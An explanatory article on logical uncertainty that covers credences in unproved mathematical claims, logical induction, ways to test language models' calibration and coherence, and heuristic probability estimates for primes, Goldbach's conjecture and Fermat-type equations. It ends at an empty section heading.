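# Logical uncertainty in language models

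## Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth follows from what a reasoner knows, but which the reasoner has not worked out. A mathematician can have this uncertainty about an unproved conjecture, or a programmer about what a long program will print. Philosophers and statisticians have studied it since at least 1950, usually with a human or an idealised machine in mind. Language models have made the subject more concrete because they will give a probability for almost any mathematical claim when asked, including claims that nobody has checked.

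The usual example is a claim about a digit of pi, such as the claim that the decimal digit at position 10^100 is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit. Yee's home page for *y-cruncher*, a program that calculates pi, lists a record of 314 trillion digits, which the technology site Storage Review reached in November 2025 after 110 days on a 384-core server. Reaching position 10^100 would require about 3 × 10^85 times as many digits, and nobody knows a shortcut.

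A careful person asked for a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) that an unknown digit of pi has a particular value will say about 0.1. To that person, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise is worth 10 cents. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out how odd this is. The digit is fixed, so nothing about it is random. Mathematicians also haven't proved that pi is normal, which would mean that all digits, and all blocks of digits of a given length, appear equally often in the long run, so the 0.1 doesn't rest on a theorem about frequencies either.

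A credence of 0.1 is still sensible. Each of the ten digits makes up close to a tenth of the known expansion, and nobody has found a quick rule for where the 7s fall. Without such a rule, betting on other credences loses money. Somebody who gave 0.3 to a 7 at each of a thousand remote positions would pay up to $300 for tickets that return about $100. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) add in *Logical Induction* that they would distrust the methods of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the digit is a 9. Mathematicians make similar guesses about primes. Before trying any divisors, Yuan would give a large number N a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

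### Why the probability axioms rule out one tenth

Standard probability theory does not allow the answer 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states the axioms this way: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A and B are logically incompatible.

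It follows that equivalent claims have equal probabilities. If A and B are equivalent, then A and not-B cannot both hold, and "A or not-B" is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(not-B) = 1 too, P(A) = P(B). Let φ be the claim about the digit, and suppose the digit is in fact a 7.

1. Arithmetic then proves φ, so φ is equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2".
2. Equivalent claims have equal probabilities, so P(φ) = P(1 + 1 = 2).
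3. P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, so P(φ) = 1.

If the digit is something else, the same lines apply to not-φ and give P(φ) = 0. There is no case in which 0.1 is permissible. (Strictly, a digit of pi is a theorem of arithmetic and not a truth of pure logic, but this offers no escape: anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be just as certain of whatever they imply.)

The argument about pi works for every theorem, so a reasoner who obeys the axioms is certain of all theorems, including those that no one will ever prove. This assumption is called logical omniscience, and the problem of logical omniscience is that no actual reasoner satisfies it.

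Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, who also proposed a weaker requirement for reasoners with limits. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether this would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem arises for every kind of logical consequence.

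The assumption is absurd in mathematics, but it does little harm in the problems to which people first applied probability theory. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives the example of two hypotheses about a coin and a run of twenty tosses, where anyone who understands the set-up can see what implies what.

One repair is to require equal credences only after somebody has proved the equivalence. Hacking and others proposed versions of this, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the credences should be before there is a proof, which was the original question. Keeping the full requirement is also a problem for anyone building a system. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, designs a theorem prover that works from credences, and drops the requirement as circular because one would already need a prover to assign the credences.

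### Thinking, observing and undecidability

Logical uncertainty can be resolved by calculation alone, whereas uncertainty about the world requires observation. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known program. If the input depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen, somebody has to look at the coin to determine the output. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, calculation is enough. Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty.

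Logical uncertainty depends on the reasoner's time and equipment as well as on the claim. Someone with five seconds and no computer can reasonably assign a credence of 0.1 to a 7 at position 87,653 of pi. That credence would be lazy for someone with a laptop and money at stake, because Yee's timings include laptops that compute 25 million digits of pi in under a quarter of a second.

Pettigrew describes a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The student writes out the four combinations of truth values for p and q and works through them row by row, growing more confident each time the formula comes out true. According to the probability axioms, the student should have been certain before drawing the table. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in the student's doubt, which seems right.

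Such changes can even follow Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. The philosopher David Corfield gave an example in a comment under Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this check, and Corfield supposes a credence of 0.1 that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. The credence that it would pass was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the revised credence in the formula is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The person already knew the area of a ring and has learned nothing about the outside world. A logically omniscient reasoner could not make this revision, because its credence in the formula would have been 0 or 1 from the start.

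Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some sentences undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. For Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, one such sentence states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The probability axioms permit a credence of 0.9 in that sentence. As Yuan explains, credences that obey them amount to a probability distribution over models, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms of arithmetic hold. An undecidable sentence is true in some models and false in others, so its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A provable sentence, such as one that correctly states a digit of pi, is true in every model. Unlimited calculation would therefore remove all doubt about the digit but would not reduce doubt about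 consistency. An open conjecture might turn out to be decidable or undecidable, so a credence in it covers both possibilities.

### Standards for a set of credences

Since the axioms are too demanding, people who test real reasoners use weaker standards. One is calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. A reasoner who gives credence 0.1 to a 7 at each of 1,000 digit positions is well calibrated if about 100 of them hold a 7. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time is poorly calibrated. But calibration alone is a fairly weak standard. A reasoner who has computed all 1,000 digits and correctly gives each claim 0 or 1 is also perfectly calibrated, but knows far more than the one who gave every claim 0.1.

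The Brier score distinguishes these two. It is the mean squared difference between credence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower is better. A reasoner who says 0.1 throughout scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 at each 7 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 everywhere else. With a 7 at one position in ten, the average is 0.09. The reasoner who has done the computation scores 0. Someone who says 0.3 throughout scores 0.13, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of claims. Scoring 0.09 instead of 0.25 requires only knowing that 7s are uncommon, so a Brier score means little without the score that the base rate alone would earn on the same questions.

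A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them and respects the logical relations among the claims. Exactly one of the ten claims that the digit is 0, 1 and so on up to 9 must be true, so coherent credences in them add up to 1. Ten credences of 0.1 are coherent, but ten of 0.15 are not, because they add up to 1.5. Coherence does not guarantee that credences are sensible, since a credence of 0.91 in 9 and 0.01 in each of the other digits is also coherent.

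An incoherent reasoner is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at the reasoner's own credences that loses money however the claims turn out. According to Pettigrew, someone with credence p in a claim should pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket that returns $1 if the claim is true. The reasoner with ten credences of 0.15 will therefore pay 14 cents for each of ten tickets, one per digit, or $1.40 in all. Exactly one ticket returns $1, so the reasoner loses 40 cents whatever the digit is.

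Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this kind of argument to defend the probability axioms, and as usually read, it also supports logical omniscience. If the digit is not a 7, a reasoner with credence 0.1 that it is will pay 9 cents for a ticket that loses in every logically possible situation. Pettigrew credits James Joyce with a parallel argument about accuracy instead of money. By the Brier score, a credence of 0 in that false claim is more accurate than 0.1 in every logically possible situation.

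The two Dutch books require very different knowledge, however. A bookmaker can exploit the ten credences of 0.15 knowing only that a digit is one of ten, but has to know the digit itself to exploit a credence of 0.1 in a 7. Logical induction, the standard that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, builds on this difference by guarding only against bettors whose strategies a computer can run efficiently. Tests of coherence in language models are limited in a similar way in practice, because the testers check credences only against the logical relations they have listed.

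### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers tune those numbers on a very large body of text until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

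One such calculation is a forward pass, in which a model converts text to numbers, runs them through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is typically the same whether the question is what 2 + 2 makes or whether a 300-digit number is prime, so a single pass has no room for a long calculation. If asked a yes-or-no question about the remote digit of pi, a model might put 0.1 on "Yes" and 0.9 on "No" after one pass. It is unclear whether that 0.1 should count as the model's credence, because it is primarily a prediction about text, and other ways of measuring credence can give different numbers.

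To produce a longer answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each pass can draw on everything written so far, so the text works as scratch paper. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to use this heavily, by writing a long chain of thought before they answer. The training consists largely of rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes, and a harder question can have a longer chain. A single pass is something like the first impression Pettigrew's student has of Peirce's Law, and the chain of thought is like filling in the truth table.

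Nothing in how a language model works forces its credences to obey the probability axioms. A model can give 0.7 to a claim in one conversation and 0.5 to its negation in another. It is not logically omniscient, and experiments are needed to find out how good its credences are.

Experimenters can use calibration and Brier score to measure how accurate a model's credences are on claims it has had no time to check. They can also test whether its credences are consistent when claims imply or exclude one another, and whether they change as they should while the model reasons. The expected future credence should equal the present one, which is called the martingale property. For example, a reasoner with credence 0.1 that the digit at position 87,653 is a 7 will end at 1 or 0 once it computes the digit, so it should expect to end on average at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If a model starts at 0.1 on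 many such digits and its credences rise to an average of 0.3 as it reasons, then either the starting credence was too low or the reasoning is introducing error.

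## Logical induction and what it requires

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the demand that a reasoner be safe from every Dutch book. They let the reasoner improve its credences day by day and require only that no efficient betting program can win unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount.

### A market in mathematical claims

The reasoner learns theorems from a deductive process, a program that adds proved sentences to a list each day and never removes any. The daily lists are finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. In the standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's job is to anticipate the list by giving high credence to sentences that will appear on it and low credence to sentences whose negations will. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an online companion to the paper, describes a reasoner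 that takes the output of a theorem prover and assigns probabilities to unproven statements.

On day n the reasoner publishes a credence Pₙ(φ) in each sentence φ, which is also the price of a share of φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the day's price. The traders are programs that take the day's prices and all earlier ones as input and then place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n stays below some polynomial in n, such as n³ steps.

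In one of the paper's examples, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture, for a net outlay of $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the trader holds $4 worth of shares and owes at most $1, so it has made a profit whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (53 cents) or false ($1.53). Before that proof, the deductive process has not ruled out 1 + 1 ≠ 2, so the trader's worst case is a loss of $6.47.

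The definition of exploitation uses the same kind of accounting. Take every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the proofs so far, and work out the trader's net worth under each one. Do this for every day. The trader exploits the market if the resulting set of values,

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ},

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, and W(…) is the value of the trades under assignment W. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a reasoner whose credences form such a market is a logical inductor.

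Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. This counts as exploitation because the gains are unlimited while the risk is bounded. A trader whose program happens to contain one remote digit of pi can profit from that digit until the proof arrives and the price adjusts, but the criterion permits this because the winnings are finite.

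Traders can also exploit prices on claims that the process never settles. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, a trader can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and, once "φ or ψ" is proved, are worth at least $10 in every case the process has not ruled out.

The criterion rules out a simple rule described on Arbital, which assigns 1 to whatever the prover has proved, 0 to whatever it has refuted and ½ to everything else. Under that rule, the prices of the ten claims about an unknown digit add up to $5, so a trader can make a Dutch book once the process has shown that exactly one of the claims holds. The trader can repeat this with new digits indefinitely.

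### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. Each day their algorithm does the following.

1. It lists the traders, by running through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid order within its limit places no order that day. Every efficiently computable trader occurs somewhere on the list, and trader number k starts trading on day k.
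2. It caps their budgets. For each trader and each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, it makes a copy of the trader and scales down the copy's orders, so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any case that the proofs so far leave open.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars. With these weights the combined trader can lose at most $2 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too.
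4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number it wants to sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. For example, if the trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, the adjusted price is p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6, so a price of 0.6 does not change. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, provided that the orders vary continuously with the prices. At those prices the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm only approximates these prices, closely enough that the profit on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars. These profits add up to less than $1 over all time, so the combined trader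 does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

The continuity condition is needed because sentences can refer to prices. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would be stable. The condition therefore requires traders' orders to change gradually as prices change. On a sequence of such paradoxical sentences, one for each day, the price then converges to 50 cents.

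### What it costs to run

The algorithm is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. It finds prices by trying one candidate list after another. As they describe it, it checks each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences the traders have mentioned, and 100 sentences have about 10^30 combinations. The paper gives no overall running time because that depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders.

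The order of the list also determines when useful traders start trading. A program that contained a language model might be a trillion bits long, and there are 2^(10^12) strings of that length. If the list ran from short programs to long ones, such a trader could be unable to start until roughly day 2^(10^12).

No algorithm can compute, in general, how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a computable function gave, for every provable sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the credence in φ stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the credence is lower than the function allows. One of the two searches must succeed, because a logical inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence eventually stays below some number less than 1. But no program can decide provability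 in arithmetic, so no such function exists.

Another practical drawback is that nobody can direct the algorithm to spend its time on Goldbach's conjecture, whereas a language model will work on whatever question it receives. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, that the way the algorithm updates its credences is "not very transparent". The algorithm serves as a proof that the criterion is achievable, but watching it run would not teach anyone much about how to reason.

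### What a logical inductor eventually gets right

The theorems apply to every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces its credences. The first is that the credence Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit, P∞(φ), for every sentence φ. If the credence kept swinging between, say, below 0.4 and above 0.6, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

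The limits are also coherent. P∞(φ) is 1 if the axioms prove φ and 0 if they refute it, and P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both hold. If φ is undecidable, P∞(φ) lies strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor thus approaches logical omniscience, but the speed at which it does so is unpredictable.

Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself, because a reasoner could satisfy it while giving credence 1 to both "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" until it had run the program. Another theorem addresses this by showing that if a fast program can write down a group of k sentences for each day n, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each group is true, then the sum of the k credences on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if finding the true sentence takes far longer than n days.

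Provability induction is the theorem that justifies the word "induction". Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a fast program can write down one after another, however hard they are to prove. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞,

and for a similar sequence of refutable sentences the credences approach 0. The paper's example is a slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Each single claim "on input n the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is provable by running the program, which might take 10 days for one input and 100 for the next. A logical inductor eventually gives the nth claim high credence by day n, with a lead over the computation that can grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

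Sometimes there is no pattern to find except a frequency. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of them are true in the long run, and the proportion is the same in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, including rules that look at the market's prices. For such a sequence,

Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

If the remote digits of pi are unpredictable, this theorem yields a credence of 0.1 that the digit at a remote position is 7. The position must be remote relative to the day, because a fast program can calculate the nth digit by day n, and a credence of 0.1 in a 7 at position n would then be exploitable. The paper uses position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(1, 1), Ack(2, 2) and Ack(3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, and Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out.

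The theorem on recurring calibration describes how often sentences are true when the reasoner gives them similar credences. It applies to a sequence of decidable sentences that a fast program can write down, if the reasoner gives infinitely many of them a credence between a and b on the day in question. If the proportion of true sentences among the first n selected this way converges as n grows, its limit is between a and b. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (The exact statement smooths the edges of the range.) If a fast program can also find out whether each selected sentence is true before the next prediction is due, a stronger result holds, and the average difference between credence and truth value goes to 0.

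### When correct credences look badly calibrated

Garrabrant and colleagues give a simple example in which the proportion never settles. They arrange claims in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each claim in the kth cluster is that the digit of pi at position Ack(k, k) is even. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give every claim a credence of 0.5.

The tenth cluster has a billion claims, and all the earlier clusters together have 111,111,111. If the tenth cluster's digit is even, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, though the reasoner gave each of them a probability of 50%. The eleventh cluster has ten billion claims. If its digit is odd, at least 90% of the claims so far are false. The proportion of true claims keeps swinging like this forever, and the reasoner looks well calibrated only when that proportion passes through 50%.

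The Brier score does not help. The reasoner with credences of 0.5 always scores 0.25. A reasoner who gave every claim a credence of 1 would score 0.1 or better at the end of the tenth cluster, but 0.9 or worse at the end of the eleventh. If the test stopped after the tenth cluster, the second reasoner would look like the better forecaster.

A credence of 0.5 is still correct, and a logical inductor's credences approach it if the digits are unpredictable. The proof uses a version of the frequency theorem restricted to widely spaced samples, in which the outcome of one claim is available before much more of the sample has been drawn. Such a sample can include only a limited number of claims from any one cluster, so the large clusters no longer outweigh the small ones.

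### Why no finite record settles the question

Asking a language model a few thousand questions cannot establish whether it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor remains one if every price on day 23 is changed to 0.

A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether the full sequence satisfies the criterion. If a record ends on day N, however absurd it is, and the prices from day N + 1 onward are those of a logical inductor, the full sequence satisfies the criterion. If the record is flawless but the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents on every later day, the full sequence violates it. So a paper that reports a model's credences on some set of problems cannot show whether the model satisfies the criterion.

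Knowing how a model works can show that it is not a logical inductor, even when its answers do not. A deployed model has fixed weights. Suppose it also has a fixed limit on how long it may think and no randomness in its answers, so that it gives the same credence to a claim every day. A logical inductor's credences must converge to 1 for every theorem and to less than 1 for every other claim. Since this model's credences never change, they would have to equal those limits already. The model would then be a program that separates theorems from non-theorems, which is impossible for arithmetic.

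### What could play the part of days

The comparison makes sense only if something about the model changes from day to day, and training is one candidate. The weights change at every step, and when developers reward correct answers to checkable problems, the checker partly fills the role of the deductive process by supplying the outcome after the model has answered. The stronger calibration result assumes this kind of feedback. But the network does about as much computation per token at the end of training as at the start, whereas a logical inductor has more computing power each day. Training also corrects only the errors that show up on the training problems, while the criterion requires that no efficient trader be able to exploit the inductor.

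Thinking tokens are easier to experiment with, since anyone can let a model reason for longer and ask for its credence along the way. On this reading, the convergence theorems apply naturally to a single claim, as does a theorem that present credences approach expected future ones. The rest of the framework fits only loosely. A deductive process lists only sentences that the reasoner may trust, but a chain of thought can contain false steps that the model then builds on. A proof checker or code-execution tool would supply a more reliable list. Provability induction also depends on carrying what one has learned from one claim to the next, but a model normally starts afresh in each conversation.

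Successive model generations may be the closest match to the days in logical induction. Each new model typically uses more computing power, and its training text can include theorems proved since the last one. When testers publish a consistent bias, developers can try to remove it, much as a trader who profits from a wrong price would help correct it. But the theorems about logical induction concern the limit, and ten or twenty models make a short sequence. Developers also change the design, the data and the training method all at once. A newer model may also do better only because its training text included the answers.

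Treating the model as a trader instead of a market avoids the question. In a comment under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, argues that if some polynomial-time program can trade using whatever mental procedure lets mathematicians guess accurately before there is a proof, a logical inductor has to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians. The same argument should apply to a fixed language model with a cap on its output, which is already an efficient program. A logical inductor would then eventually match any such model, though this could take a very long time, depending on where the model is in the list of traders.

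### Finite tests that the theorems suggest

A tester can still base finite tests on the theorems, in effect by choosing a few traders by hand and setting a deadline. To test convergence, the tester could ask for a model's credence in the same claim after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and more tokens of reasoning, and look for claims where the credence keeps moving up and down. A model that gives 0.5 at every length passes this test without having learned anything, and a credence that has settled by 64,000 tokens could still change at 128,000.

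One test of limit coherence is whether longer reasoning brings a model's credences in theorems close to 1 and its credences in refutable claims close to 0. A failure is hard to interpret because there is no computable deadline for convergence, so a credence of 0.6 in a theorem after a million tokens does not violate limit coherence. Looking for a finite Dutch book on related claims tests coherence more directly, but only for the amounts of reasoning that the tester tries.

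To test for provability induction, one could write a program whose outputs always have some property, show the model the outputs for small inputs, and ask whether the property holds for inputs that would take too long to run. The test also needs families of false claims, since a model that labels every claim true would score perfectly on true ones. Good results would show only that the model picks up the patterns tested, whereas the theorem covers every pattern that a fast program can write down, including kinds absent from the training text.

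A made-up program that scrambles its input and prints a remainder between 0 and 7 may be a better test of pseudorandom frequencies than the obvious one, remote digits of pi, because a model can learn from ordinary text that the expected answer for pi is 10%. If the program's remainders are evenly spread, the model should give a credence of about 0.375 to a result below 3. However, testers can rule out only the shortcuts they have tried, so a model that departs from 0.375 may be making an error or may have found a regularity they missed. They would have to compute some of the answers to find out.

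To test recurring calibration, testers group claims by credence and count how many in each group are true. This works only for claims with known answers, which excludes open conjectures, and it can mislead when many claims depend on the same few facts. If 1,000 independent claims each deserve a credence of 0.5, the proportion that turn out true will usually be within about 3 percentage points of 50%. If ten underlying facts decide 100 claims each, the proportion can easily be 30 points off. Questions generated from a few templates or programs may be closer to the second case, so the number of independent facts behind a benchmark matters more than the number of questions.

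## Heuristic estimates for claims too costly to check

A tester can ask what credence the available arguments support even when nobody knows whether a claim is true. Mathematicians often get such a credence from a heuristic estimate, a probability or quantity derived from simplifying assumptions that further arguments can revise.

The most common assumption is that two things are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state this as a rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but no information about how A and B are related, we estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise that if we find a connection. They credit the rule to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao.

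### The chance that a large number is prime

A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. One number in p is a multiple of p, so a random number is not divisible by p with probability 1 − 1/p. If divisibility by one prime is independent of divisibility by another, the probability that x is prime is the product of these factors over all primes below x. Christiano and colleagues solve for a density of primes that fits this product and get about 1/ln x, which agrees with the prime number theorem. For a number near 10^100, this gives about 1 in 230, the same as Yuan's figure.

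Ruling out small divisors raises the chance. Every prime of this size passes the test "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5", so

P(prime, given a pass) = P(prime) / P(pass).

The chance that a whole number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15. This follows without any assumption, since exactly 8 of any 30 consecutive whole numbers pass all three tests. For a number that passes, dividing the initial 1/230 chance of being prime by 4/15 raises the estimate to about 1/61. Ruling out divisibility by each further prime p multiplies the estimate by p/(p − 1).

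| Divisors ruled out | Combined factor | Chance of being prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 115 |
| 2, 3 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 1 in 77 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 3 × 5/4 = 3.75 | 1 in 61 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3.75 × 7/6 = 4.375 | 1 in 53 |
| All 168 primes below 1,000 | about 12.3 | 1 in 19 |
| All 78,498 primes below 1,000,000 | about 24.6 | 1 in 9 |

The right credence therefore depends on what the reasoner has noticed. The last digit alone reveals whether 2 or 5 divides a number, so anyone who sees that it ends in 7 should already be at about 1 in 92. Adding up the digits to rule out 3 brings the chance to 1 in 61. A tester who used 1 in 230 as the reference answer for numbers ending in 7 would mark sensible credences as too high. (A computer can test a 100-digit number for primality in a fraction of a second, so these figures are for a reasoner without one.)

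Divisibility by different primes is only approximately independent, and the error grows with the size of the primes. A composite number near 10^100 has a prime factor no larger than about 10^50, so a number of that size that is not divisible by any prime up to 10^50 is certainly prime. The product of the factors gives it only a 0.89 chance of being prime. One reason is that the product assigns some probability to numbers with three different prime factors above 10^40, which would be far larger than 10^100.

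### Sums of two primes

Goldbach's conjecture covers infinitely many even numbers, so checking them one by one can never confirm it. A heuristic estimate can still indicate where an exception is likely to be. A large even number N can be written as the sum of two positive whole numbers in about N/2 ways. In most of these pairs, each number is prime with probability close to 1/ln N. If we treat these probabilities as independent, we expect about N / (2 ln² N) of the pairs to consist of two primes.

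Some connections between the two numbers are easy to find. If one is odd, so is the other, which doubles the estimate. If 3 does not divide N, both numbers escape 3 with probability 1/3, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate needs a factor of 3/4. The corrections for all odd primes multiply to about 0.66 when N has no small odd prime factors, and to more when it has some. The corrected estimate is then at least

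0.66 × N / ln² N.

For N = 100, which is divisible by 5, the estimate is about 4. The true number is 6 (3 + 97, 11 + 89, 17 + 83, 29 + 71, 41 + 59 and 47 + 53). If the pairs are independent and the expected number of ways is λ, the chance that there are none is about e^(−λ).

| Even number near | Expected ways, at least | Chance of no way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 1 in a million |
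| 10,000 | 78 | 1 in 10^34 |
| 10^18 | 380 trillion | 1 in 10^(167 trillion) |

Almost all the risk of a counterexample is among small numbers, which are easy to check. If someone has checked every even number up to 10^18, the chances for all larger ones add up to roughly 1 in 10^(167 trillion), because they shrink so quickly.

Nobody should adopt that number as a credence. Christiano and colleagues point out that such probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, and leave out the possibility that someone will find a connection that overturns the estimate. For example, the uncorrected formula would predict 290 trillion ways to write an odd number near 10^18 as a sum of two primes, but there is at most one, because one of the primes has to be 2. Doubt about Goldbach's conjecture should come almost entirely from the possibility of such an overlooked connection. This makes a credence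 of 0.99 or 0.999 in the conjecture defensible, and the choice between them depends on how often such estimates fail.

### Sums of two cubes

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a clear case of failure. Suppose b is at most a. Then a³ + b³ is one of the a³ whole numbers from a³ + 1 to 2a³. There are a sums of this form, one for each b, and about 0.26a cubes in the same range, since c can run from a + 1 to about 1.26a. If the sums and the cubes are unrelated, the expected number of matches is

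a × 0.26a / a³ = 0.26/a.

The sum of these terms over all a grows without limit, though very slowly. Christiano and colleagues estimate about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. If we also treat different values of a as independent, the estimated probability of infinitely many solutions is 1. In fact there are none, which is the exponent-3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem.

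A search up to a million finds nothing, an outcome with a heuristic probability of about e^(−3), or 5%. That is a reason for suspicion, but the search alone could not correct the prediction, because the remaining terms still add up to infinity. The correction comes from algebra. Write A for a³ and B for b³. If A + B = c³, then

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³.

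One solution therefore produces a larger one. If a term on the left is negative, moving it to the other side gives a solution in positive numbers. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This means the terms 0.26/a are not independent chances, so the assumption behind the estimate was false.

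For fourth powers the same method works well. It gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has any solution. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%, and accounting for the multiples of any solution, which are also solutions, lowers it to 1.4%. Correcting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7%, and correcting for their remainders when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2%. After a modest number of further checks it falls to about 0.01%, and Fermat's Last Theorem confirms that there are no solutions.

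Predictions of rare solutions can also be right, even though the one for cubes was wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic estimate predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. A search up to 400,000 would have found no solutions to either this equation or the one for cubes, and only the algebra could have shown which prediction to trust.

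Christiano and colleagues regard the cubic case as unusual. They took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This shows how widely the method applies, but it doesn't give a failure rate, since nobody knew which of them were true.

### Evidence from the digits of pi

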